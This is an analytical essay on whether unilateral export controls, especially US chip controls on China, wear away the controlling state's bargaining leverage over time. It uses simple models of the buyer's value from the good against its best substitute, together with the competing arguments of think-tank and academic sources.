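# Do unilateral technology controls erode the controller's leverage over time?

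## What a technology control is and what leverage it gives

An export control is a law that stops firms from selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Eighteenth-century Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth, and several prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get round the ban so that the new country could manufacture for itself. The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. Congress passed a peacetime export control law in 1949, partly with the Soviet Union in mind.

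A government may restrict a good to keep it from a rival, or to bargain by continuing supply only if the buyer does something in return. Bargaining depends on leverage, which is what the controller can get the buyer to do by threatening to withhold the good or offering to supply it. But a threat gives the buyer a reason to make the good itself or find another seller, so the next threat may be less effective. People have long disagreed about how far this happens, partly because they use "leverage" for several different quantities.

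### How American licensing works

The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department, cover weapons and military equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover mostly "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Nearly every item under ITAR needs a licence, whoever the customer is, while under EAR the need for a licence depends on the item, the country, the customer and the intended use. An American firm that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is also legally exporting it.

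Both sets of rules cover foreign products that contain American parts, but ITAR is stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a foreign firm needs an American licence under EAR to re-export most listed items only if controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent. ITAR has no such threshold. A foreign-made product with "even one U.S.-origin ITAR-controlled component of any value" cannot pass from one NATO member to another without the State Department's approval. A manufacturer can avoid the 25 per cent rule by reducing the American share, but to avoid ITAR it has to remove every ITAR-controlled part, a practice known as design-out.

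Since 1969 Congress has also told the government to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can already get a comparable good from a supplier the control does not bind. Under the regulations, officials assess whether the foreign item is of comparable quality, whether the country in question can obtain it, and whether the quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective. An exporter denied a licence can sometimes win on appeal by showing foreign availability.

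Some controls apply to named firms and organisations. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign ones that it regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to sell to them. The department can still allow large sales. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Because the list works by name, a business may also escape the control when a listed firm sells it. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, the department did not list the new company, and Honor resumed its dealings with American suppliers.

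The foreign direct product rule goes furthest, because it can apply to goods with no American parts. It brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it. The department extended the rule in 2020 to firms anywhere that used American tools to make chips for Huawei, and in December 2024 to a range of chips and chip-making equipment.

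### Acting alone and acting with allies

A state's control is unilateral when the other states able to supply the good do not impose matching restrictions. For most of the Cold War the United States tried to avoid imposing controls alone. From 1949 it and its European allies coordinated their embargo lists through a committee called CoCom, but the American list stayed stricter than the common one. By the late 1960s members of Congress and industry experts were complaining that this put American companies behind European and Japanese competitors. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Under its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, no member can block another member's sale.

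The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict a Korean or Taiwanese factory without the agreement of the factory's government. The United States still needs other governments to agree, however. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align controls on chip-making equipment, and its December 2024 rules exempted countries whose policies matched its own.

### Leverage as the difference between two values

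Suppose a buyer gets a value *v* each year from the controlled good, after paying for it, and would get *s* from the best available substitute. That might be a rival's product, a home-made or smuggled one, or some way of doing without. The controller attaches a condition that would leave the buyer worse off by *c*. The buyer ends up with *v* − *c* if it complies and *s* if it refuses, so it complies only when *c* is less than *v* − *s*.

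That difference is the most the controller can obtain. How much of it the controller gets depends on how well each side negotiates. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, describe the same limit as a "participation constraint". The target will not accept a deal that leaves it worse off than refusing, so the most a powerful state can demand is the slack in that constraint. Their example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The threat to withhold those machines from China gives leverage only to the extent that China cannot buy or build a close substitute.

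The table follows two imaginary buyers over four years, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. Both have the same substitute, which improves at the same pace every year. One buyer uses a technology that is quickly becoming more valuable, while the other uses a mature one.

| Year | *s*, both buyers | *v*, growing technology | Leverage | *v*, mature technology | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
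| 1 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 55 | 130 | 75 | 105 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 170 | 95 | 110 | 35 |
| 4 | 100 | 220 | 120 | 115 | 15 |

Suppose the controller wants factory inspections that would cost the buyer 70. In year 1 both buyers refuse. From year 2 the first buyer would accept, even though its substitute has improved, but the second never will. The quality of the substitute alone therefore doesn't determine how much leverage is left.

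"Faster" here means by a larger absolute amount, not by a larger percentage. In the growing case, *s* rises by 150 per cent and *v* by only 120 per cent, yet leverage doubles because the absolute difference between them doubles. If those percentage rates persist, however, leverage eventually falls. Suppose *v* starts at 100 and grows by 25 per cent a year, while *s* starts at 40 and grows by 35 per cent. Leverage rises from 60 to about 155 over the first eight years, so a controller that looked only at that period would see no erosion, but it then falls and is gone by the twelfth year.

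The arithmetic leaves out the controller's own losses. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, points out that export controls close profitable markets, and that a threat is credible only if the government can withstand pressure from those at home who would lose money. He adds that the goods a target needs most may also be the ones that earn exporters the most. A large *v* − *s* may then come with a strong domestic lobby against using the control.

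The model also treats the buyer as a single actor. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that the United States and China press both foreign firms and foreign governments, and a firm may value a good quite differently from its government. Frieden gives the example of a concession that the target country's military is blocking. General aid to the government may change nothing, but military aid that depends on the military's consent might.

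Allies matter because they determine *s*. If another country sells an equally good product and has capacity to spare, *s* is close to *v* and the controller has almost no leverage, however large its own market share. Even when other suppliers cannot expand, controlling part of the supply gives less leverage than the controller's share suggests. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, finds that power rises disproportionately as a state approaches control of the whole supply of an input. For example, suppose a factory's output varies with the square root of the input it receives and is worth 100 at full supply. A state that withholds half the input reduces that value by 29, while a coalition that withholds all of it reduces it by 100, so controlling the second half of the supply adds more than twice as much leverage as controlling the first. In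 a separate model, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that "joint threats", such as cutting off dollar finance and semiconductors at once, are particularly effective because defiance on one matter brings punishment on many.

### Market share, localisation and the performance gap

People discussing export controls often conflate leverage with the seller's lost market share, the localisation rate (the share of a country's purchases that its own firms supply), or the performance gap between the controlled good and its substitute. This may be because all three are easier to measure than leverage.

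A hypothetical country buys 100 machines a year, 60 from the controller's firms, 30 from a third country and 10 from its own makers. After a control, it buys 20, 70 and 10. The controller's firms have lost 40 percentage points of market share, but the localisation rate is still 10 per cent. Third-country firms have taken the sales, which is called backfilling. If their machines work as well, the controller has lost most of its leverage even though the buyer's own industry has not grown. In another hypothetical case, the buyer's government orders its factories to use domestic machines that often break down. Localisation rises from 10 per cent to 50, but *s* barely improves, and the controller still has something the factories badly want.

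The performance gap is misleading in a different way, because value is not proportional to performance. Two chips that each run at half speed may do the work of one fast chip with some extra electricity and programming, in which case *s* is not far below *v*. But a tool that comes within a tenth of the required precision may be useless for the job. A fall in the seller's share sometimes reflects only the control itself, since a complete ban reduces that share to zero whether or not anyone has built a substitute.

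### Why a ban is weaker than a threat

Before a cut-off, the buyer has *v*, and the controller threatens to reduce that to *s*. After a full ban, the buyer is already at *s*, so the controller has nothing more to withhold and can only offer to ease the ban. The amount at stake is still *v* − *s*, but it tends to shrink faster from then on because the customers shut out by the ban now turn to the substitute. The buyer can't recover the money it spent on replacing the good even if the ban ends, and the firms that received that money will argue against letting the foreign product back in.

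Leverage also depends on whether the buyer believes the controller's threats and promises. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance that refusing will leave it without the good, and *q* its estimate of the chance that complying will secure supply. The buyer complies only if *c* is less than (*p* + *q* − 1)(*v* − *s*). With both estimates at 80 per cent, a difference of 120 between *v* and *s* supports a demand of up to 72. If the buyer thinks it will probably lose the good whatever it does, say with *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 20, the controller can obtain nothing, however much the buyer needs the product. The same formula applies to an offer to lift a ban, except that a buyer that has already lost its supply once will probably put *q* lower.

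A government can sometimes win concessions by lifting a control. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and in July it withdrew the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. China's restriction on magnets was also a control, so both governments were bargaining with controls. The Congressional Research Service reports former officials' concern that such trades contradict an earlier American practice of refusing to negotiate on these terms. An offer of relief can also fail. When Washington approved sales of the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and were not prepared to make concessions for it, whatever its value to Chinese firms.

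Some cut-offs carry no condition. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Nothing in the paper suggests that Washington wanted those users to do anything to regain access. The cut-off therefore gave Washington no leverage over them, and it probably lowers *q* for every foreign customer who was watching.

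Buyers also act before anyone threatens them. In one version of Clayton and colleagues' model, firms choose in advance what to produce at home, and the prospect of a cut-off makes them shift production there. The prospect of a reward has a smaller effect because it doesn't change the value of refusing. Frieden notes that substitutability can also change, and cites Nazi Germany's invention of polyurethane to replace rubber.

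### Choke points and strategic assets

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers one explanation for why *s* can be low for many buyers at once. Firms seeking efficiency converge on a few well-connected intermediaries, and newcomers have reason to join where others already are, so the resulting network runs through a handful of hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, so a bank without it is in serious trouble.

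In their account, a state needs more than a central position in a network to cut others off. SWIFT is based near Brussels, so the United States needed European agreement to exclude anyone from it. The internet's hubs were largely American, but the US government lacked the domestic institutions to make American companies exclude other states, and it gathered intelligence from the traffic instead. Some markets have no single point of control. Oil, for example, has too many sellers.

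They also expect states to try to leave a network when it is used against them. Established networks are hard to change in the short and medium term, but states stay in them only while they gain more than they lose by staying. They write that the initial American decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) concludes from this that states that hold hubs will resist their dependents' attempts to diversify.

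The theory fits payment systems better than machinery. A bank cannot usefully leave SWIFT until its counterparties leave too, whereas a factory can change its supplier of machine tools without waiting for others to switch. If a choke point in manufacturing lasts, it must be mainly because the product is hard to make.

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) rates how strategic an asset is as the product of its importance, its externality (the costs or benefits that private firms and individual military bodies ignore when they make their own decisions) and the degree to which that externality favours one nation over its rivals. An asset that scores zero on any of these is therefore not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are very important to an infantry platoon but are not strategic in this sense, because most nations can easily make or buy them.

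Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which an asset can be strategic. "Cumulative" assets, such as aircraft engines, have high barriers to entry because experience and scale build on themselves. "Infrastructure" assets, such as nineteenth-century railways, spread benefits across a whole economy. "Dependency" assets, such as nitrate, have few substitutes and a supply that somebody could cut off. Germany needed nitrate for explosives in the First World War, but Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply and the British blockade stopped the shipments. German chemists had a synthetic process, and Ding and Dafoe suggest that Germany might have lost much earlier without it. They take the idea of dependence from the economist Albert Hirschman, who defined it in 1945 as the part of a country's well-being that its trading partners have the power to take away, which is very nearly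 *v* − *s*.

These logics can conflict. American firms held around half the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Restricting sales to China would exploit China's dependence, but because the industry is also cumulative, revenue that moved to European and Japanese rivals could help them build a lasting advantage. Using leverage can thus weaken the market position it comes from. Ding and Dafoe also warn against judging a whole industry at once. In 1986 Washington treated all machine tools as strategic and negotiated limits on imports, although new suppliers of some types were appearing in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, and Japan dominated only particular kinds, such as grinders for ceramics. Leverage likewise needs to be estimated separately for each type of tool.

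### The question

Whether controls erode leverage can be measured in two ways. The first is how much smaller *v* − *s* is at a given date than it would have been without the control. The second is how many years *v* − *s* stays above the cost of whatever the controller wants. A control might reduce *v* − *s* considerably and still leave a decade of usable leverage. It might also cause no reduction in a market where the leverage was about to vanish anyway.

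Answering the first question requires estimating what would have happened without the control, which market-share figures alone can't establish. China adopted a national policy for building a leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its chip controls, so some of the later rise in Chinese substitutes would have happened anyway. The control may also lower *v*, because a seller that loses revenue may have less to spend on the next generation of its product. Commercial satellites, encryption software and chip-making equipment each have a long enough record to allow at least a rough comparison, but AI chips do not yet. For AI chips, the demand would be that foreign developers change how they test, secure and release their models. Assessing the leverage behind that demand requires estimating whether *v* − *s* will exceed what the developers and their governments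 would lose by making that change, and for long enough that someone could make the demand credibly.

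## The case that controls wear leverage away

People who think that controls erode leverage hold that *s*, the value of the buyer's best substitute, rises faster under a control than it would without one, and that *v*, the value of the controlled good, may grow more slowly. Most of them have China's chip industry in mind. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch (2024) made this case in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American companies that sell chip-making equipment, funded the work. Triolo (2026), in *Innovation under Pressure*, an essay for the journal *American Affairs*, describes how Chinese companies and officials responded to the controls. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, extends the argument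 to AI chips. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a research institute whose supporters include corporations.

Whitney and colleagues describe two ways for China to escape a control. They use "designing out" to mean replacing American technology with something comparable from a Chinese or third-country supplier, and "designing around" to mean developing a technique that makes the controlled item unnecessary. Their main example is advanced packaging, which connects several chips so closely that they work almost as one. It might deliver the performance of a leading chip without the foreign machines needed to make one. A government that only checks whether China has copied a particular machine would miss this kind of workaround.

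### A market for the substitute

A new chip-making tool improves when a factory uses it every day and reports problems to the maker. But a factory that can buy a proven foreign tool has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic one, so the domestic tool stays worse. Public money did not solve this problem in China. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, another CSIS analysis, put public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion. Chinese firms were meant to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025 but supplied about 30 per cent. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the United States and its allies tightened controls, and 35 per cent by 2025.

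According to the erosion argument, the controls caused much of that rise by giving factories that feared losing foreign tools a commercial reason to work with local suppliers. Triolo thinks Chinese factories would otherwise have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. An industry insider told him the switch to domestic tools was the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Triolo expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support.

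Much of the learning came from making memory chips, which are somewhat easier to produce than the logic chips that do the computing. The memory maker CXMT lost access to American tools in January 2025 and became what Triolo calls a "key incubator" for domestic toolmakers, while Yangtze Memory has managed without American tools since 2022. Triolo expects the experience to carry over to logic chips. Castro says that Huawei similarly gained customers for its AI chips and expanded its research and production when foreign competitors were restricted.

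The controls were not the only cause. Beijing was still spending, Chinese tools were improving, and officials reportedly told companies to buy domestic equipment even when it was less advanced. Whitney and colleagues respond that Chinese companies had kept buying American technology despite years of self-sufficiency targets, and would probably have continued to do so wherever American products were the best. This is persuasive for the most advanced tools, but less so for simpler ones, where a Chinese product might soon have been good enough to win orders even without the controls.

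### Companies and officials with a common aim

Chinese leaders had long wanted a self-sufficient chip industry, but Chinese chip companies wanted the best machines, which were mostly foreign. Whitney and colleagues date the start of the companies' shift toward self-sufficiency to April 2018, when American restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE. The much broader controls of October 2022 then led companies to pursue it for their own protection. An employee of a leading American chip company told the researchers that the 2022 rules had poured "jet fuel" on Chinese innovation.

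*Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, another CSIS paper, by Koren, Kennedy and colleagues, agrees that the controls brought together Chinese organisations that had not been equally committed to replacing American technology. By the paper's count, the Commerce Department added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its Entity List from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. A company not on the list can see from those numbers that it might be added too.

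American suppliers have become cautious as well. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that the controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. A supplier that had to stop selling to one Chinese customer also became less likely to take on others, perhaps because it feared they would resell its products to the restricted firm. The controls therefore created demand for substitutes even among Chinese companies that could still legally buy American products.

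Chinese organisations have obstructed each other even though they share a goal. Triolo describes one camp around Huawei, which the state planning agency and a vice premier support, and another around SMIC and the established toolmakers. The industry ministry, which oversees the main chip investment fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence. The fund has $47 billion for its current phase but has spent it slowly because officials are nervous after earlier corruption scandals. SMIC gave in to pressure to reserve most of its advanced production for Huawei, and other companies resent Huawei for hiring away their engineers. Some of the money and talent is probably going into duplicated work, so the substitutes may arrive later than they would if these organisations were united.

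### Lost sales and the next generation of products

Chip companies fund new products largely from sales of existing ones, so losing Chinese customers may hold *v* down. Reinsch writes in *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that a private company that is not making money is not investing in research. In the economic model in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), losing the Chinese commercial market reduces American chipmakers' revenue, which could reduce their research spending.

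The evidence for this premise is thin so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Many American toolmakers' sales to China were still growing in 2025, although the companies told CSIS that sales would have grown much faster if Chinese customers had not been designing out American tools. Slower growth doesn't force a company to cut research, especially if other customers will buy everything it can make. The loss could matter more over a decade or two, because China is the world's largest chip market and the revenue American firms lose there would pay for their rivals' research.

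### Assurances that buyers stop believing

Frequent policy changes reduce *q*, the buyer's estimate of the chance that complying will secure its supply. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) describes the case of Nvidia's H20 chip. Washington banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, but began issuing licences only in August, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. That September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by one already restricted, and within weeks it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Koren and colleagues argue that this kind of bargaining also puts off allies, who fear that Washington will trade away a control after they have imposed it.

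Slow licensing can have a similar effect without any change of policy. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, gives the example of Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean companies that use American tools in their Chinese factories. In 2025 Washington withdrew their standing permission to import the tools and replaced it with annual licences. By August 2026 both were reportedly testing Chinese tools, although neither had decided to use them on a large scale.

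In July 2026, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China (Fortune, 2025), ran a "flash survey" of 31 respondents, mainly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that two-thirds had licence applications pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. According to official figures, the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025.

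Most important for the erosion argument, 82 per cent of companies had pending licences for items with "comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers". For 64 per cent, both Chinese and other foreign suppliers sold an alternative. Because of delays, 73 per cent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55 per cent to other foreign competitors, while 64 per cent had lost market share in China. More than a quarter reported that the Chinese government had retaliated against their sector.

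These percentages come from very few companies. Zheng prints a base of 21 for one set of questions and 20 for another, but gives none for the questions about alternatives and lost sales. Those figures would all fit a base of 11, which would make the 82 per cent nine companies, but they would also fit a base of 22. The survey counts companies, not licences, yet its summary says that "most pending export licenses" are for items available elsewhere, and Khalid turns the figure into four out of five applications. The exporters judged what was comparable, whereas the government's test of foreign availability also covers whether other suppliers can deliver enough to make the control ineffective. Khalid, who is sympathetic to the council's case, advises readers to treat its numbers as "a complaint, not a neutral audit".

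A second survey, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, supports the same conclusion, but it also reached companies through industry groups, in this case three trade associations. Of the 31 export compliance staff who responded, more than half reported average waits of over 180 days, and 54 per cent said they had lost business as a result.

Even if the 82 per cent figure is accurate, it does not show that controls wear leverage away. If a comparable product was already on sale, *v* − *s* was small before the delay began, and the United States had little leverage to lose. The sales that went to Chinese competitors are better evidence, because they give those competitors money and experience they can use to improve.

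### What remains after the control ends

Engineers put to work because of a control keep what they have learned after the control is repealed. According to Koren and colleagues, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies during the weeks in 2025 when Washington restricted chip-design software, and its sense of urgency continued after the restrictions were lifted. China's newer investment commitments are also likely to outlast any single American policy. A state venture fund launched in late 2025 may raise up to $144 billion for fields including chips and AI, and an official described its investment horizon as fifteen to twenty years.

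The substitute also gains political support. Castro reports that Chinese industry associations and government agencies often oppose going back to American suppliers when Washington relaxes its rules. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better AI chip than the H20, Beijing discouraged companies from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports. The H200 was probably better than China's own chips, and Chinese companies might have valued it highly, but their government evidently put more weight on being able to do without it.

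### Two formal models

In the model of coercion by Clayton and colleagues, leverage can disappear before anyone has imposed a control. Their basic version concerns financial services such as payment systems. A dominant state, the "hegemon", owns a global system that becomes more useful as more countries join. Each of the other countries has a home system that becomes more useful as more of its own firms use it. Events happen in this order:

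1. Each government taxes or subsidises its firms' use of the two systems, and cannot change its mind later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: make a payment *T* and change how much it uses each system, or lose access to the global one.
3. The firms accept or refuse, and then produce with whatever they can still use.

Economists solve a model like this backward, starting with the last step. The last two steps follow the logic of *v* − *s*. If *V* is the value to a firm of producing with access and *V*° the value without it, the hegemon sets *T* at its maximum, *V* − *V*°, which leaves the firm with *V*°. The hegemon also presses firms to use their home system less, because this lowers *V*°.

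Each government foresees this at the first step. Its firms will end up with *V*° whatever they do, so it tries to make *V*° as large as possible. The home system improves with use, and it loses every transaction that goes through the hegemon's system. The government's best policy is therefore to subsidise the home system and ban the hegemon's. When every government does this, the hegemon has no power left, even though it has not cut anyone off.

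An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country gets 100 from using the global system, but would get only 40 if it then lost access, because it had neglected its own system. If it bans the global system from the start and builds up its own, it gets 60. A hegemon that takes everything it can will take 60 and leave the country with 40, so the country prefers the ban. If the hegemon instead commits in advance to taking only a fifth, the country keeps 80 and stays, and the hegemon gets 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a hegemon does better by committing to take a small enough share than by making no commitment. They suggest that international organisations can provide such a commitment.

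The complete break depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the hegemon takes the entire gain from access. If the country could bargain for part of that gain, it would lose that part under a ban. The second is that using the foreign product makes the home product worse. If it doesn't, a country can keep buying abroad without weakening its fallback, and the case for a ban disappears. Clayton and colleagues call full fragmentation an extreme outcome, and their more general model predicts only a tendency in that direction. The model also assumes that a country cannot build a new system after losing access, so it can't be used to estimate how long a substitute would take.

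Their finding that power rises steeply near complete control strengthens the erosion argument, because a rival industry could seriously damage the controller's leverage with only a small share of the world market. By their account, a tenth of the supply can be enough for a medium-sized country that wants to resist. China is a much larger buyer and would need more than a tenth of the supply of most things.

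Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises a game-theoretic analysis by Yoon and colleagues of how strict a control should be. They find that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow evasion to continue. The most effective controls fall in between, with carefully calibrated enforcement and manageable compliance costs for companies. For a stricter control to backfire in this way, the rival must increase its research effort in response. A country already spending as much as it usefully could would not do so, and the stricter control would only deny it more. China did respond after October 2022, if Triolo and Whitney and colleagues are right, but a further tightening might do less to speed up a programme that already has the highest political priority.

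### Selling to keep the buyer dependent

If controls destroy dependence, a government could try to preserve it by letting its companies sell. The chip industry argues that customers who buy American chips also build their software around them, which makes it hard to switch. Castro recalls that five years ago Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology and wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In his view, each customer driven away by controls helps finance a competing system. Whitney and colleagues add that Washington learns what equipment China is buying from American companies' sales. They warn that American officials would "lose a key point of leverage" if China stopped using American technology, since threats of new controls would then achieve little.

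This argument's weakest point is its assumption that the United States could later use the dependence it had preserved. To get concessions, a seller must at some point interrupt supply, which gives its customers a reason to leave. The companies making the sales would also lobby against any interruption. Castro names no concession that Washington obtained while Nvidia dominated the Chinese market. Selling may not even preserve dependence, because a government that fears coercion may limit its purchases, as Beijing appears to have done with the H200.

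The dispute over chip-design software gives the premise some support. Chinese companies still depended on the American products in 2025, and Washington lifted its restrictions in a deal that restarted shipments of rare-earth magnets. But American companies could already buy those magnets before the dispute, so the deal only restored access they had lost. One harmful result for the United States was Beijing's funding for rival software.

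Castro can reply that he doesn't need the premise. He wants the United States to keep its technological lead and influence, and sales help with that even if Washington never threatens to stop them. Restraint is a better answer for those who do care about leverage. Koren and colleagues want the United States to stop using export controls as bargaining tools and keep them for genuine security needs, preferably in small coalitions of allies. Customers would then have less reason to leave, and threats would still work on the rare occasions when Washington made them. The commitment result in Clayton and colleagues' model supports this reply, but it also implies a limit on how much a restrained controller can ask for. In the example above, the country would lose 60 if it were cut off, but it would build its own system rather than regularly give up more than 40.

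## The case that leverage lasts, or lasts long enough to be used

People who doubt that controls erode leverage rarely deny that China wants to replace American technology, but they doubt that greater motivation will get it there much sooner. Some expect leverage to last wherever a technology is hard to copy and keeps improving. Others expect it to run out, but think a few years' delay justifies the controls if someone makes use of the time. Both groups tend to support chip controls, which can obscure their disagreement about the long run.

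### Wanting a substitute and being able to make one

Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS paper funded by the RAND Corporation, makes the fullest case that leverage lasts. Allen notes that a 2006 Chinese government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2015, the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set market-share targets for domestic chip-making tools, and the state chip fund invested in a toolmaker called AMEC. The American restrictions on ZTE, which opened the present era of chip controls, came in April 2018, so they cannot have caused these earlier efforts.

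The controls could still have enlarged China's effort to build its own chip industry, and some of Allen's evidence is weaker on this point. He mentions that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion from the state in 2021, before the broad American controls of October 2022. But the United States had already imposed an export ban on ZTE in 2018, three years before that funding. Allen reports that in the years after the ban, Beijing changed its chip policy considerably and told local governments to do everything they could for the industry.

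Allen also compares segments of the chip industry. A September 2024 review by Bernstein, an equity research firm, found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen argues that China's progress in a segment depends on how complex the technology and its market are, and that the severity of American controls predicts it poorly. Fear of a cut-off may persuade a factory to try a domestic tool, but the tool still has to work. On this view, *s* rises slowly in a hard technology however much the buyer spends, while *v* keeps rising as long as the leading firms improve their products.

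### What solar cells and electric cars show

Allen compares the chip industry with solar manufacturing. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Much of this equipment resembles the machines that process silicon wafers for chips, though it is less sophisticated, and Naura makes both kinds. Allen concludes that the outcomes differ mainly because chip-making tools are much harder to build.

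Tesla, an American company, helped China develop its electric vehicle industry. It began a large push into manufacturing in China in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. A Chinese state newspaper reported that by November 2024, more than 95 per cent of the parts for Tesla's Shanghai factory came from within China. The suppliers now also sell to Tesla's competitors, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival Chinese firms.

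These cases show that a country can build a substitute without a control to provoke it, but not that controls fail to speed substitution up. Suppose a country takes six years to master an easy technology that nobody restricts. A hard technology would take it twenty years without a control, but takes fourteen with one. Anyone comparing the two industries would see faster progress in the unrestricted one and might conclude that controls do the controller no harm, even though this control shortened the controller's lead by six years. Governments mostly restrict the hardest technologies, so we should expect this pattern whether or not controls speed substitution. The Bernstein comparison has the same problem.

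Allen says he cannot be certain that controls would have prevented China's rise in solar cells or electric vehicles, and he warns against using anecdotes to guess what would have happened otherwise. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative American think tank American Compass, is much less cautious. It describes a quarter-century in which the result "has always been the same": technology transfer, rapid gains by favoured Chinese firms, and loss of leadership. "Always" is too strong, because American companies sold chip-design software in China for years and Chinese companies still depended on it in 2025.

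Tesla's experience supports the narrower point that foreign firms also teach when they sell or invest. Chip toolmakers' service staff likewise trained Chinese customers to get the most out of the machines, and before October 2022 this help sometimes extended to contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. A control therefore has opposite effects on *s*, because buyers try harder to replace the good but get less help from foreign firms. We can't tell from solar cells and electric cars which effect is larger for chips.

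Allen uses a deliberately extreme thought experiment to argue that sales don't reduce China's motive to develop its own technology. In it, the United States lets China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it likes. China buys them, copies what it can and goes on funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the supply to continue. This is convincing for submarines, because their only customer in China is a navy that puts security first. But the submarine case has no equivalent of China's chip factories, most of which are businesses that preferred proven foreign tools while they could get them.

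### Frightening buyers without stopping them

Allen accepts that controls increased China's desire for domestic tools. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to Yangtze Memory, the company reportedly began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers reportedly worked on it full time. But Allen says faster progress requires the ability to build the tools as well as the desire for them.

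His explanation is that the early controls frightened Chinese companies without taking much away from them. Between 2018 and 2020, Chinese toolmakers could still buy American components and hire American experts. The rules of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of this access, but he suggests that Chinese interest in domestic tools was already close to its maximum by then. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers fits this account. It grew very fast before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021.

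The slowdown has other possible explanations. Allen himself suggests that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign tools and for a while needed fewer domestic ones. The figures also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be spending heavily. After his paper came out, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market reportedly rose to 35 per cent in 2025. The later controls may have affected the quality of these firms' products, but they evidently didn't stop the firms from selling more.

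Allen concludes that half measures are the worst choice, because a weak control has nearly all the drawbacks of a strong one and few of the benefits. For example, some American rules covered only goods shipped from American soil, so toolmakers supplied China from their factories elsewhere. The three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times all American exports of such equipment to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Allen's advice seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues, who favour intermediate strictness, but he thinks China was already doing almost all it could, so a stricter control would have prompted little extra effort.

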